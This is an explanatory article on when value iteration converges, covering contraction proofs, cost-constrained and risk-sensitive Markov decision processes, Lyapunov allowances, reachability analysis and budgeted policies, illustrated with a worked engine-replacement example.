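# Convergence of value iteration under cost constraints and risk-sensitive objectives

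## What does a contraction guarantee in value iteration?

A Markov decision process models repeated decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At each step, the decision-maker observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, is a method for solving such a model. It starts from any guess about how good each state is, then improves the guess by repeatedly applying the same update.

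Because its update is a contraction, value iteration converges to the right answer at a known rate from any starting point. Many practical problems, however, require more than a high average reward. For example, energy use may have to stay under a limit, or avoiding a rare disaster may matter more than small everyday gains. Adding such a requirement changes the update, and the new update may not be a contraction.

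### A two-state example

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. An engine is either good or worn, and each period its owner keeps or replaces it. Keeping a good engine earns 1, and half the time the engine is worn by the next period. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing either kind costs 0.5 and guarantees a good engine next period.

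A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "keep a good engine, replace a worn one". The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each period of delay. Here γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 next period counts as 0.9 today, and one ten periods away counts as about 0.35. The value function of a policy gives the expected total of discounted rewards from each state onwards, so with two states it is a pair of numbers.

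The Bellman operator, T, takes any pair of guesses V and returns a new pair. For each state it computes the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, once for each action, and keeps the larger result:

(TV)(good) = max { 1 + 0.9 × [½V(good) + ½V(worn)], −0.5 + 0.9 × V(good) }

(TV)(worn) = max { 0.2 + 0.9 × V(worn), −0.5 + 0.9 × V(good) }

In general notation, with r(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s and s′ for the next state, (TV)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }. Value iteration applies T to its own output, and one pass over all the states is a sweep. Starting from zero, the engine example goes like this:

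| Sweep | V(good) | V(worn) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3448 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.3448 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.4 | 3.9103 |
| 3 | 1.873 | 0.886 | 3.4718 |
| 4 | 2.2416 | 1.1857 | 3.1246 |
| Limit | 5.3448 | 4.3103 | 0 |

The limit is a fixed point of T, meaning a value function that T leaves unchanged. In the worn state, for example, −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.3448 = 4.3103. The policy settles much sooner than the values. In the first sweep, keeping the engine gives the larger number in both states. From the second sweep onwards, replacing it gives the larger number in the worn state, which is the optimal choice. At the second sweep, the values are still less than a third of the way to their limit.

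### Why the Bellman operator contracts

The last column of the table measures error in the sup norm, the largest difference between two value functions over all states, written ‖V − W‖. An operator is a contraction in this norm if some fixed factor below 1 shrinks the distance between every pair of inputs. For the Bellman operator the factor is γ:

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖ for all V and W.

The guarantee requires a fixed contraction factor below 1 that holds for every pair of points. The map x ↦ x + 1/x, on the numbers from 1 upwards, brings every pair of points closer together, but it has no fixed point and its iterates grow without bound, because the shrinking weakens as the numbers grow.

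In the proof for T, fix any state and let f(a) be the score of action a using V for the future values, and g(a) its score using W. Let a₁ be the best action under f. Since the maximum of g is at least g(a₁), max f − max g is at most f(a₁) − g(a₁). Swapping f and g bounds the difference in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most the largest gap between f and g at any single action. For example, if f has scores (3, 5) and g has scores (4.5, 4), the maxima differ by 0.5, while the largest gap at one action is 1.5.

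We still need to bound f(a) − g(a). The rewards cancel, leaving γ times the expected value of V(s′) − W(s′). An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so this is at most γ‖V − W‖. The same bound holds in every state, which proves the contraction.

The argument requires that the maximum run over the same actions for both inputs, and that the expectation be an average, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If W ruled out an action that V allowed, g(a₁) might not exist, and a tiny change in the input could change the maximum by a large amount. Both conditions may fail when the objective changes. A cost limit can make the permitted actions depend on the values themselves, and a risk measure replaces the expectation.

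A contraction is useful because of a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922. It applies to any complete space, which means a space with a notion of distance and no missing limit points; value functions on finitely many states form one. On such a space a contraction has exactly one fixed point V*, and the iterates V₀, V₁, V₂, … satisfy

‖Vₖ − V*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖V₀ − V*‖

from any starting point V₀. The reasoning is short. Each step of the iteration is at most γ times as long as the previous one, so all the steps together have finite length and the iterates must settle somewhere. Two different fixed points are impossible, because applying T would leave them where they are and also bring them closer together.

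The theorem uses one inequality to show that a fixed point exists, that it is unique, and that value iteration converges to it at a geometric rate. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the convergence proof for value iteration in Coq, a system in which a computer checks every step, so there is little room for doubt about the result.

The rate γ is an upper bound on the ratio of the error after a sweep to the error before it. In the engine example, this ratio is 0.813, 0.900, 0.888 and 0.900 for the first four sweeps, never more than γ. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size therefore takes at most log 100 / log(1/γ) sweeps, rounded up, which is 44 at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The number of sweeps needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows even faster with γ, because the values themselves also grow. Rawat counts 59 sweeps to bring the engine example within 0.01 of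 its limit at γ = 0.9, and 847 at γ = 0.99.

Contraction also provides a stopping rule. Users can't measure the true error because V* is unknown, but Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if one more sweep changes no entry by more than ε(1 − γ), every entry is already within ε of V*. The policy that acts on those values can lose more than ε, up to 2εγ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the values allows a loss of 1.98 in the policy. This amplification matters much more when a neural network approximates the values and the error never goes away.

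### Convergence, uniqueness and the right answer

It is easy to run together three questions about an iterative method, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart:

- Do the iterates converge?
- Is the fixed point unique?
- Is the fixed point the solution that the user wanted?

If T is a contraction, Banach's theorem guarantees that value iteration converges to V*, the unique solution of V = TV. The user wants the best value that any policy can achieve, and showing that V* equals this value requires a separate proof.

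For the ordinary problem, Rawat gives a two-part proof that V* is the optimal value. First, under any policy, even one that randomises or remembers the whole past, the expected one-step reward plus the discounted V* of the next state cannot exceed V* of the current state, because T takes the maximum over actions. Repeating this for n steps leaves a remainder of order γⁿ, which vanishes as n grows, so no policy beats V*. Second, the policy that always picks the maximising action achieves V*. Ordinary value iteration therefore meets all three criteria, which is perhaps why textbooks seldom dwell on the distinction.

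If an operator is not a contraction, its iterates may fail to converge, or it may have more than one fixed point. The map x ↦ −x has a single fixed point, 0, but its iterates from 1 alternate between −1 and 1 forever. Under x ↦ x, every number is a fixed point, so the iterates stay wherever they start. Gan and Mandal (2026) give a less artificial example in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, where expected future cost must stay below a limit after every history the process can reach. For each state, their operator updates the set of reward and cost totals that a permitted policy might achieve. Assigning the empty set to every state is a fixed point, but it is useless whenever a permitted policy exists. Iteration from a badly chosen start can end at an unwanted fixed point or fail to converge. Iteration from a large enough set converges to the right fixed point, and the proof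 uses monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output) instead of contraction.

That last case also shows that a failed contraction does not prove divergence. Contraction is sufficient for convergence, and a proof that it fails usually gives two inputs that one application of the operator moves further apart, which does not determine what happens over many applications. For example, the operator that turns (x, y) into (0.9x + 2y, 0.9y), whose matrix Rawat uses to make a similar point, has (0, 0) as its only fixed point. From (0, 1), the first step gives (2, 0.9), so the sup-norm error doubles. The error peaks at about 7.7 on the ninth and tenth steps, then falls below 0.01 by the hundredth. It eventually shrinks because both diagonal entries of the matrix are 0.9, and the 2 only delays this.

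In this example, weighting errors in y 40 times as much as errors in x makes the same operator a contraction with factor 0.95, which proves that the iteration converges. Whether an operator is a contraction therefore depends on the norm, and changing the weights sometimes repairs the proof. An operator may also be an eventual contraction, meaning that several applications together contract even though a single one does not.

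Value iteration can converge without a contraction. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) replace contraction with global stability, which means that an operator has exactly one fixed point and its iterates approach that point from every start, though at no guaranteed rate. They require this only of the operator for each fixed policy, not of the Bellman operator itself. Under some further conditions on order, they prove that value iteration converges from suitable starting points. Their main application is deciding when to stop a costly process if future costs are undiscounted, where contraction methods can fail. Without a guaranteed rate, a user cannot say in advance how many sweeps are enough, and a small change between two sweeps no longer proves that the error is small.

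### Cost limits and measures of risk

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the task is to maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit. Suppose each engine replacement has a cost of 1, discounted like the rewards. The optimal policy above then has an expected total cost of 3.10 when the engine starts in good condition. If the limit is 2, the best policy within the limit replaces a worn engine with probability only 0.41, which lowers the expected reward from 5.34 to 4.67.

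The optimal policy now has to randomise, which the ordinary problem never requires. Gan and Mandal point out that the limit applies only to the expected cost as calculated at the start, so runs with low costs can offset runs with very high ones.

Risk measures account for that spread directly. One of them, conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, is the mean of the worst α share of outcomes. A gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 9. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes is half 0s and half 10s, so the CVaR is 5. At α = 1, the CVaR is the ordinary mean.

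Entropic risk uses every outcome but weights the bad ones more heavily. For a random return X and a risk-aversion parameter β > 0 it is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)].

The formula gives a certainty equivalent, which is the sure payment that a decision-maker with that degree of caution would find as good as the gamble. For the same gamble, it is 8.41 at β = 0.1 and 2.30 at β = 1. It approaches the mean as β shrinks towards zero and the worst outcome as β grows.

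In a process with many steps, the risk measure can be applied once or at every step. Static risk applies it once, to the whole return. Nested risk applies it at every step, to that step's reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin twice, winning 10 for each heads and nothing for tails, without discounting. The total is 0, 10 or 20, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 5. The nested calculation starts with the second toss, where the worst half of outcomes is tails, so its CVaR is 0. The same is then true of the first toss, so the nested CVaR of the game is 0.

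If a single draw decided the total, with the same three probabilities, the nested calculation would also give 5. The nested answer can therefore depend on when the rewards arrive as well as on how likely each total is, which Grand-Clément describes as one of the main drawbacks of nested risk. Nested risk is attractive because it fits the step-by-step form of the Bellman operator. With a discount factor below 1, an operator that applies CVaR at every step is still a contraction, so value iteration converges to a unique fixed point, but that fixed point can differ from the CVaR of the total.

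## Which cost constraints keep the Bellman operator a contraction?

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is optimal from the starting state is also optimal from every state it reaches later. Value iteration depends on this property, called Bellman's principle of optimality, because it describes each state s by a single number V(s). That number is enough only if the best way to continue from s does not depend on how the process got there. A limit on expected cost can break this principle, which is a problem for value iteration even before the question of contraction arises.

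### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv published a small example of the problem in 1996. A process starts in state x and moves with equal probability to region 1 or state y. At y the decision-maker picks action a, which leads to region 2, or action b, which leads to region 3. Once the process enters a region, it never leaves. The reward per step is $0 in region 1, $10 in region 2 and $20 in region 3.

Each region contains some bad states, and the long-run expected share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. The share is 20% in region 1 and 10% in region 3. In region 2 it is low enough for action a to satisfy the limit.

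Action b breaks the limit when judged from x, because ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%, so the optimal policy chooses a. Action b is better when judged from y, because it gives twice the reward and 10% is within the limit. The policy that is optimal from x is therefore not optimal from y, although nothing about y has changed.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the policy is still optimal at y if the limit there accounts for what the other branches use up. Suppose the process reaches y with probability p, the other branches have an average bad share of m, and the overall limit is d. The bad share w from y onwards must then satisfy

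p·w + (1 − p)·m ≤ d, which means w ≤ (d − (1 − p)·m) / p.

In Haviv's example, this gives (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05. Under a 5% limit, only action a is permissible at y, so the original policy is optimal again. Chong and colleagues prove the general version for policies that satisfy a Bellman equation with a penalty on cost and a few standard conditions.

This restores a form of the principle, but the adjusted limit can be hard to defend. The process cannot enter region 1 from y, yet the bad states of region 1 still determine what is permissible at y. Chong and colleagues give a second example, in which the adjustment loosens the limit instead. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time. Without a lottery win, living carefully means being broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the adjusted limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2) / 0.01 = 10.2, or 1,020%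 of the time. No behaviour could exceed that, so the optimal policy is to squander the winnings.

Haviv proposed requiring every run, with probability 1, to stay within the limit in the long run. This rules out squandering the lottery money, but no policy can meet the requirement in his example, because half of all runs end in region 1. Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit only where a decision can make a difference, which here means regions 2 and 3. Action b is then optimal at y from either starting point.

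The difficulty also arises outside long-run averages. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must cross a cave with expected wheel damage of at most 5. If it heads for tunnel A, a sensor reading then suggests rocks or no rocks, with equal probability. Continuing through A has an expected damage of 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the optimal policy continues through A even after a bad reading, when tunnel B is still available with lower expected damage. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A rover that re-planned after the reading would switch to B, but overall it would earn less reward than if it had chosen B at the outset.

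In both examples, the best continuation depends on events in branches the process did not take. An operator that uses only V(s) cannot account for those events.

### Why the optimal policy may randomise

The engine example limits the expected discounted cost to 2. Replacing a good engine only wastes money, which leaves two sensible policies that always act the same way in the same state. Never replacing the engine has a cost of 0 and a reward of 3.45. Always replacing a worn engine has a cost of 3.10, which is over the limit, and a reward of 5.34.

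A policy that randomises between these two has an expected cost and reward on the straight line between them. At a cost of 2, that line gives the optimal reward of 4.67. Mixing helps here because it lets the owner use the whole allowance instead of stopping at a cost of 0. Without a limit there would be no reason to mix, because a mixture is never better than the better of the two policies.

For a finite problem, a linear program finds the right mixture directly. Its unknowns are the frequencies ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the process is in state s and takes action a. The program is:

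maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = 1[s′ is the start] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equations say that the process can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. Everything is linear in ρ, including the cost limit. For an engine that starts in good condition, the solution is:

| State | Keep | Replace |
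|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.09 | 0 |
| Worn | 2.91 | 2.00 |

Dividing each entry by its row total recovers the policy. In the worn state, the probability of replacement is 2.00 / 4.91 = 0.41. The program has one equation per state plus one cost limit, so some optimal solution has at most one more positive frequency than there are states. The corresponding policy therefore randomises in at most one state.

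The linear program avoids Haviv's problem because its unknowns describe every branch at once, from a given start. The price is that a new start requires a new solution. The program also needs known transition probabilities and a finite number of states. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put its running time at roughly the cube of the number of state-action pairs, and point out that it is unclear how to extend it to learning in an unknown environment. Value iteration extends to that setting much more easily, which is why people have looked for limits that it can handle. (Turning the limit into a price on cost is another route, which raises convergence problems of its own.)

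### The fixed-set test

Let F(s) be the set of action probabilities that a limit permits in state s. The natural constrained version of the Bellman operator is

(T_F V)(s) = max over π in F(s) of Σₐ π(a) { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

If F(s) is never empty and does not depend on V, the constrained operator is a contraction with factor γ. The proof for the ordinary operator works without change, because the maximum is taken over the same set for any two inputs. This is true whether F(s) contains ten actions or a complicated set of probabilities.

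The proof also works with extra terms in the objective, provided they do not involve V. In *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, Mai and Jaillet (2020) consider bonuses and penalties that depend on the action probabilities in each state, such as a bonus for acting less predictably. These terms cancel just as the rewards do. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) subtract a cost from the reward every time an agent acts. This cost does not rule out any action, and the resulting operator still contracts by γ.

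If F(s) depends on the values being iterated, the proof fails and the iteration may not converge. Suppose a machine has only one state. Running it fast earns 1 and costs 1 per step, while running it slowly earns and costs nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on total discounted cost is 5. A natural rule is to keep an estimate C of the future cost and run the machine fast whenever 1 + 0.9C ≤ 5. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9C after a fast step and 0.9C after a slow one.

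Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10, 4.69, 4.22, 4.80, 4.32, 4.88, and so on. From 4.10 on, they stay between 4 and 5 without settling, because this operator has no fixed point. A fixed point C would have to be 10 if the machine always ran fast, or 0 if it always ran slowly, but running fast is forbidden when the estimate is 10 and permitted when it is 0. The operator is also far from a contraction. It maps 4.44 to 4.996 and 4.45 to 4.005, so a gap of 0.01 grows about a hundredfold.

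Randomising gives the correct answer in this example. If the machine may run fast with whatever probability just meets the limit, C converges to 5 and the probability to ½. But this example has only one state, so there are no other branches. With several states, imposing the same limit afresh in each one is a different problem from imposing it once at the start, as Haviv's example shows.

### An allowance for each step

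The simplest way to keep the operator a contraction is to divide the cost limit into equal allowances. Suppose the process always ends within N steps and its total expected cost must be at most d. Chow and colleagues describe a step-wise scheme that permits, in each state, only action probabilities with an expected next cost of at most d/N. These sets depend only on the model, so the operator T_F is a contraction. Any policy that stays within every allowance also meets the overall limit, because N allowances of d/N add up to d.

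The scheme lowers the reward because an allowance left unused in one state cannot be used in another. In the discounted engine example, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 10, so a limit of 2 becomes an allowance of 0.2 per step. The owner may then replace a worn engine with probability at most 0.2. A good engine needs no replacement, so its allowance goes unused. The expected cost is only 1.23 of the permitted 2, and the reward is 4.21 instead of 4.67.

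The loss can be much larger. Chow and colleagues tested several methods on a grid of 625 squares, where a vehicle had up to 200 steps to reach its destination and could cross obstacles at most 5 times in expectation. Dividing 5 by 200 gives an allowance of 0.025 per step, which almost rules out crossing an obstacle on purpose. The policies from this scheme met the limit but scored little better than the very cautious policy they started from.

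Chow and colleagues also describe an older two-stage scheme. The first stage ignores reward and iterates to compute an upper bound on future cost. The second iterates to maximise reward over the actions this bound permits. Each stage is a contraction on its own because the cost bound stays fixed during the second. On the grid, this scheme was about as conservative as the step-wise one.

### Allowances from a Lyapunov function

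Equal allowances are wasteful because some states need to incur more cost than others. Chow and colleagues give each state its own allowance, L(s), for all the cost from that state onwards. They borrow the idea from control theory, where a Lyapunov function measures something like the energy left in a system and proves stability by never increasing. In state s, the permissible action probabilities are those with

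Σₐ π(a) { c(s, a) + E[L(s′)] } ≤ L(s).

The cost of this step plus the next state's expected allowance must not exceed the current state's allowance. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that the expected total cost from the start is at most L(start). If L(start) ≤ d, every policy built from permissible actions satisfies the original limit.

To make sure that something is always permissible, the method begins with a baseline policy that already satisfies the limit, and picks an L that this policy obeys. L then stays the same while V changes, so the operator

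(T_L V)(s) = max over permissible π of Σₐ π(a) { r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] }

passes the fixed-set test. There is no discount factor in this formula, because Chow and colleagues assume that the process always ends within a bounded time. They obtain a contraction by weighting the norm. The weight of a state is the longest expected time to the end under any permissible policy, and since every step uses up one unit of that time, the factor is 1 − 1/(largest weight). If the largest weight is 200, the factor is 0.995.

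The fixed point of T_L is the best reward among the policies that L permits, which may be lower than the best reward under the original limit. Chow and colleagues prove that the two are equal for a particular L if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check, because measuring the distance requires a good idea of the optimal policy.

In practice, the procedure is repeated with better and better baselines. For each baseline, the unused part of the limit is spread over the expected remaining steps and added to the baseline's expected costs to get L. In the engine example with discounting, the policy that never replaces the engine leaves the whole limit of 2 unused, so L = 2 in both states and a worn engine may be replaced with probability 0.2, as before. The policy with this replacement probability becomes the new baseline. Its expected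 cost is 1.23 from the good state and 1.51 from the worn state, so 0.77 of the limit is unused. Adding this to both costs gives L(good) = 2.00 and L(worn) = 2.27. L is now larger in the worn state, and the permissible replacement probability rises to 0.30. Further rounds give 0.35 and 0.38, approaching the optimal 0.41.

Chow and colleagues call this safe policy iteration, and prove that every policy it produces satisfies the limit and does at least as well as the one before. It converges to the optimum in the engine example, but this is not guaranteed in general. Recomputing L from the current policy changes the permissible sets between rounds, so Banach's theorem applies within a round but not to the whole procedure. The same is true of their safe value iteration, which recomputes L after every sweep.

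On the grid, safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well at every density of obstacles. Safe value iteration also always met the limit, but its reward fell as obstacles became denser, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Both methods follow the same rule for L, so the theory alone would not have predicted this difference.

### Worst-case safety

Some limits concern the worst moment of a run instead of its total cost. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, asks from which states a controller can keep a system out of failure forever. Let ℓ(s) be a safety score that is positive in failure states and negative elsewhere, and let f(s, a) be the next state. The value V(s) is the worst score that the system will ever reach if the controller acts as well as possible, and it satisfies

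V(s) = max { ℓ(s), minₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

A state is safe if its value is not positive. Many versions add an adversary that chooses the worst possible disturbance at each step.

The available actions do not depend on V here, but the update is still not a contraction, because it does not discount the future. If no score exceeds 1, the constant functions V = 5 and V = 6 are both fixed points, so the distance between them stays at 1 after each update. Starting the iteration too high will therefore make every state appear unsafe.

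Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version. *λ-Reachability* (2026) states it for a fixed policy, and with a choice of actions it becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ max { ℓ(s), minₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

Taking a maximum or a minimum never widens the largest gap between two value functions, and the factor γ then shrinks it. The update is therefore a contraction in the sup norm, with a unique fixed point that approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. This makes it possible to learn safety values from experience. According to Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, traditional grid methods are practical for systems of up to about 6 dimensions, while Fisac and colleagues reported results with 18.

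However, discounting changes the value that the iteration computes. It is equivalent to assuming that the run ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, so distant failures count for less. Suppose that a crash with score 1 is unavoidable in k steps and that every state before it has score −1. The undiscounted value is 1, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. The discounted value is −1 + 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.9 this is negative from k = 7 onwards, so the method wrongly labels the state as safe. At γ = 0.99 the same error begins at k = 69. The iteration still converges at the promised rate, but the limit is wrong for any crash that is far enough away.

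A different way of discounting avoids this error. If h(s) is zero in safe states and positive in failure states, the update V(s) = max { h(s), γ minₐ V(f(s, a)) } is also a contraction. An unavoidable crash of size 1 in k steps has value γᵏ, which is always positive. The remaining difficulty is numerical. At γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps away has a value of only 0.005, which a small approximation error could hide. Researchers are still working on contractions that keep the set of unsafe states exact. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes one and traces the approach to the discounted formulation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues.

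Reachability analysis also leaves out reward and expected cost. Once the safe states are known, a second iteration can maximise reward using only actions that keep the system in those states, which passes the fixed-set test. However, a worst-case analysis treats a very unlikely disturbance as if it were certain, which Ganai and colleagues say can make the result excessively conservative.

### Putting the accumulated cost in the state

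A hard limit on total cost, one that no run may ever break, becomes easy to state if the process remembers what it has spent. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits of this kind. They give the example of a car, which cannot run on the fuel it expects to have on average. They replace each state s with an augmented state (s, u), where u is the cost so far. With a budget B, an action is permissible in (s, u) only if u plus the cost of the action is certain not to exceed B. For a discounted process the operator is

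(TV)(s, u) = max over permissible a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′, u + c)] },

where c is the cost of the step. The permissible actions now depend on the augmented state and not on V, so the test applies. One complication is that an action may be within the budget today but lead to a state where every action would exceed it. Such dead ends have a value of minus infinity, which would spoil the sup norm, so they need to be removed beforehand. They never occur if some action without cost is always available.

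Haviv's problem also disappears, because a run can no longer exceed the limit on the grounds that other runs stay below it. Randomising has no advantage either, since every action a permissible policy might take must be certain to respect the limit, and the policy can take the best of them. Suppose the engine's owner may make at most two replacements ever. The augmented state records how many remain, so two states become six. The best policy replaces a worn engine whenever it can, and earns 4.32 from a good engine with both replacements left. That is less than the 4.67 available under the limit on expected discounted cost, partly because runs can no longer offset one another and partly because late replacements now count in full. Mguni and colleagues handle a cap on the number of actions in the same way.

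The engine is an easy case because it has only three possible totals. In general, the number of totals can double with every step. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. This requires only a single state, with a choice at each step to take or leave one item. Finding an optimal policy is therefore NP-hard, and with two or more limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. The contraction factor is still γ, but a single sweep may have to visit an exponential number of states.

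Rounding the costs makes the computation much faster. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem. When they rounded each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, a 100-step problem took 2 seconds, and the policy could exceed the budget by at most 10%. Running the rounded method with a slightly smaller budget keeps the policy within the original one, but the reward may drop sharply, because the optimal value of a problem with a hard budget limit can jump after a tiny change in the budget.

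*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) also adds the budget to the state but uses a penalty instead of a ban. The remaining budget z starts at d and becomes (z − c)/γ after a cost of c. Dividing by γ keeps the budget in current terms, since a cost one step later counts for less. The objective is to minimise a task cost, which has its normal value at each step while z is at least 0 and a large value n once z is negative. Every action remains available in every state, so for any finite n this is an ordinary decision process in (s, z) and its operator contracts.

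For finite n, however, the fixed point solves a slightly different problem. With n = 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, breaking the budget costs about 1,000 in total, so an optimal policy will accept a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking it to reduce other costs by 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values rise towards those of the hard-limited problem as n grows, but the hard-limited problem has infinite costs, and they can solve it only approximately, by choosing a large n.

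In return, a single policy can cover a range of budgets, because the budget is the starting value of z. Since z falls by the cost actually incurred, the policy doesn't have to choose how much budget to carry into each possible next state. Under a limit on expected cost, a budgeted policy has to make that choice at every step.

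## Does value iteration converge when the policy is given a cost budget to spend?

A budgeted policy takes the remaining budget as an input, so it does not need to be recomputed when the cost limit changes. Value iteration converges to such a policy if the operator uses known costs to check that a choice fits the budget, because the operator is then a contraction. If the check uses cost estimates that the iteration is still updating, the operator is not a contraction, and there is no general proof that the iteration converges.

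### Checking the budget against known costs

Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced budgeted decision processes for online advertising. An advertiser with one budget and many users needs to know how much reward an extra dollar would buy from each user. They therefore compute V(s, b), the best expected reward from state s when the expected cost may be at most b. The policy picks an action a and also a budget b(s′) for every state that might come next:

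V(s, b) = max { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′, b(s′))] }

subject to c(s, a) + γ E[b(s′)] ≤ b.

The budgets assigned to the possible next states only have to fit within the remaining budget on average, so one state may receive more than remains and another less. When the process reaches s′, the policy must act on the budget assigned to s′, even if that differs from the amount actually left.

In the engine example, where each replacement costs 1, V(good, b) is 3.45 + 0.609b until b reaches 3.10, and 5.34 after that. V(worn, b) is 2 + 0.609b until b reaches 3.79, and 4.31 after that. With a worn engine and a budget of 2, the owner can replace the engine and carry over (2 − 1)/0.9 = 1.11 to the next period. This earns −0.5 + 0.9 × V(good, 1.11) = 3.22, the best possible for that budget.

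The permissible choices depend on the budget b and the model's costs, but not on the value function V. Boutilier and Lu also assume that every state has a zero-cost action, so at least one choice is always permissible. The operator therefore passes the fixed-set test and is a contraction with factor γ.

The difficulty is that the value functions can become very large. If the policy may randomise, V(s, b) is concave and piecewise linear in b, and the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of sweeps. In a model with 15 states, 50 exact sweeps produced an average of 3,066 segments per state and took 1,055 seconds. Merging similar segments after every sweep cut the time to 18 seconds, but some values were wrong by as much as 4.84. Merging during the first 45 sweeps and computing the last five exactly took 29 seconds and reduced the largest error to 0.21. Boutilier and Lu attribute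 this improvement to the contraction. But with their discount factor of 0.975, five sweeps are only guaranteed to remove 12% of an error, so the error must have shrunk much faster than in the worst case.

The budget still limits only the expected cost. When Boutilier and Lu simulated 1,000 users with a budget of 10 each, the average spend was 10.01, but 32.7% of users exceeded their budget and 28.7% exceeded it by at least half. Recalculating each user's budget from what was actually left reduced overspending but cut total reward from 18,110 to 6,329.

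A budget that limits how many times something can happen works like the cap on engine replacements. In *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023), a policy learned from recorded decisions may depart from the recorded behaviour only a fixed number of times. The operator contracts by γ. In *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026), every action reduces the budget by at least 1. The values for a budget of b then depend only on those for smaller budgets, so value iteration reaches the exact values after finitely many sweeps, whether or not the operator contracts.

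### Checking the budget against estimated costs

Boutilier and Lu's operator assigns a budget to each possible next state, which requires a list of those states and their probabilities. A system that learns from experience has no such list, and continuous states cannot be listed. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) presents an operator that does not need one.

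The augmented state is (s, β), where β is the current budget. The augmented action is (a, β′), where β′ is the budget for the next step. For each augmented action, the method keeps a pair of numbers: Q_r, the expected total reward of taking it and then continuing, and Q_c, the expected total cost. One application of the operator does the following:

1. For each possible next state s′, look up the pairs (Q_r, Q_c) of all augmented actions there.
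2. Find the probabilities over those actions that give the highest expected Q_r while keeping the expected Q_c at or below β′. If there is a tie, take the lowest cost.
3. Average the resulting pair over the next states, multiply it by γ, and add the immediate reward and cost.

The second step is a small constrained problem, and its solution mixes at most two actions. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2018), in *A Fitted-Q Algorithm for Budgeted MDPs*, give an example that comes down to three options:

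| Option | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 11 |

With a budget of 1.5, the best choice is A or B with equal probability, which earns 6. With a budget of 2.5, the best choice is B or C with equal probability, which earns 10.5. Mixing A and C is never worthwhile, because at a cost of 2 it earns 6.5, while B alone earns 10 at the same cost.

In general, the solution can be found by plotting every option with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, leaving out any option that costs more than the cheapest one with the highest reward. The solution is the point directly above the budget β′ on the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing the plotted points. If the neighbouring corners have costs q₁ < q₂, the policy picks the more expensive one with probability (β′ − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁). If the budget exceeds every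 cost on the edge, the policy picks the option with the highest reward.

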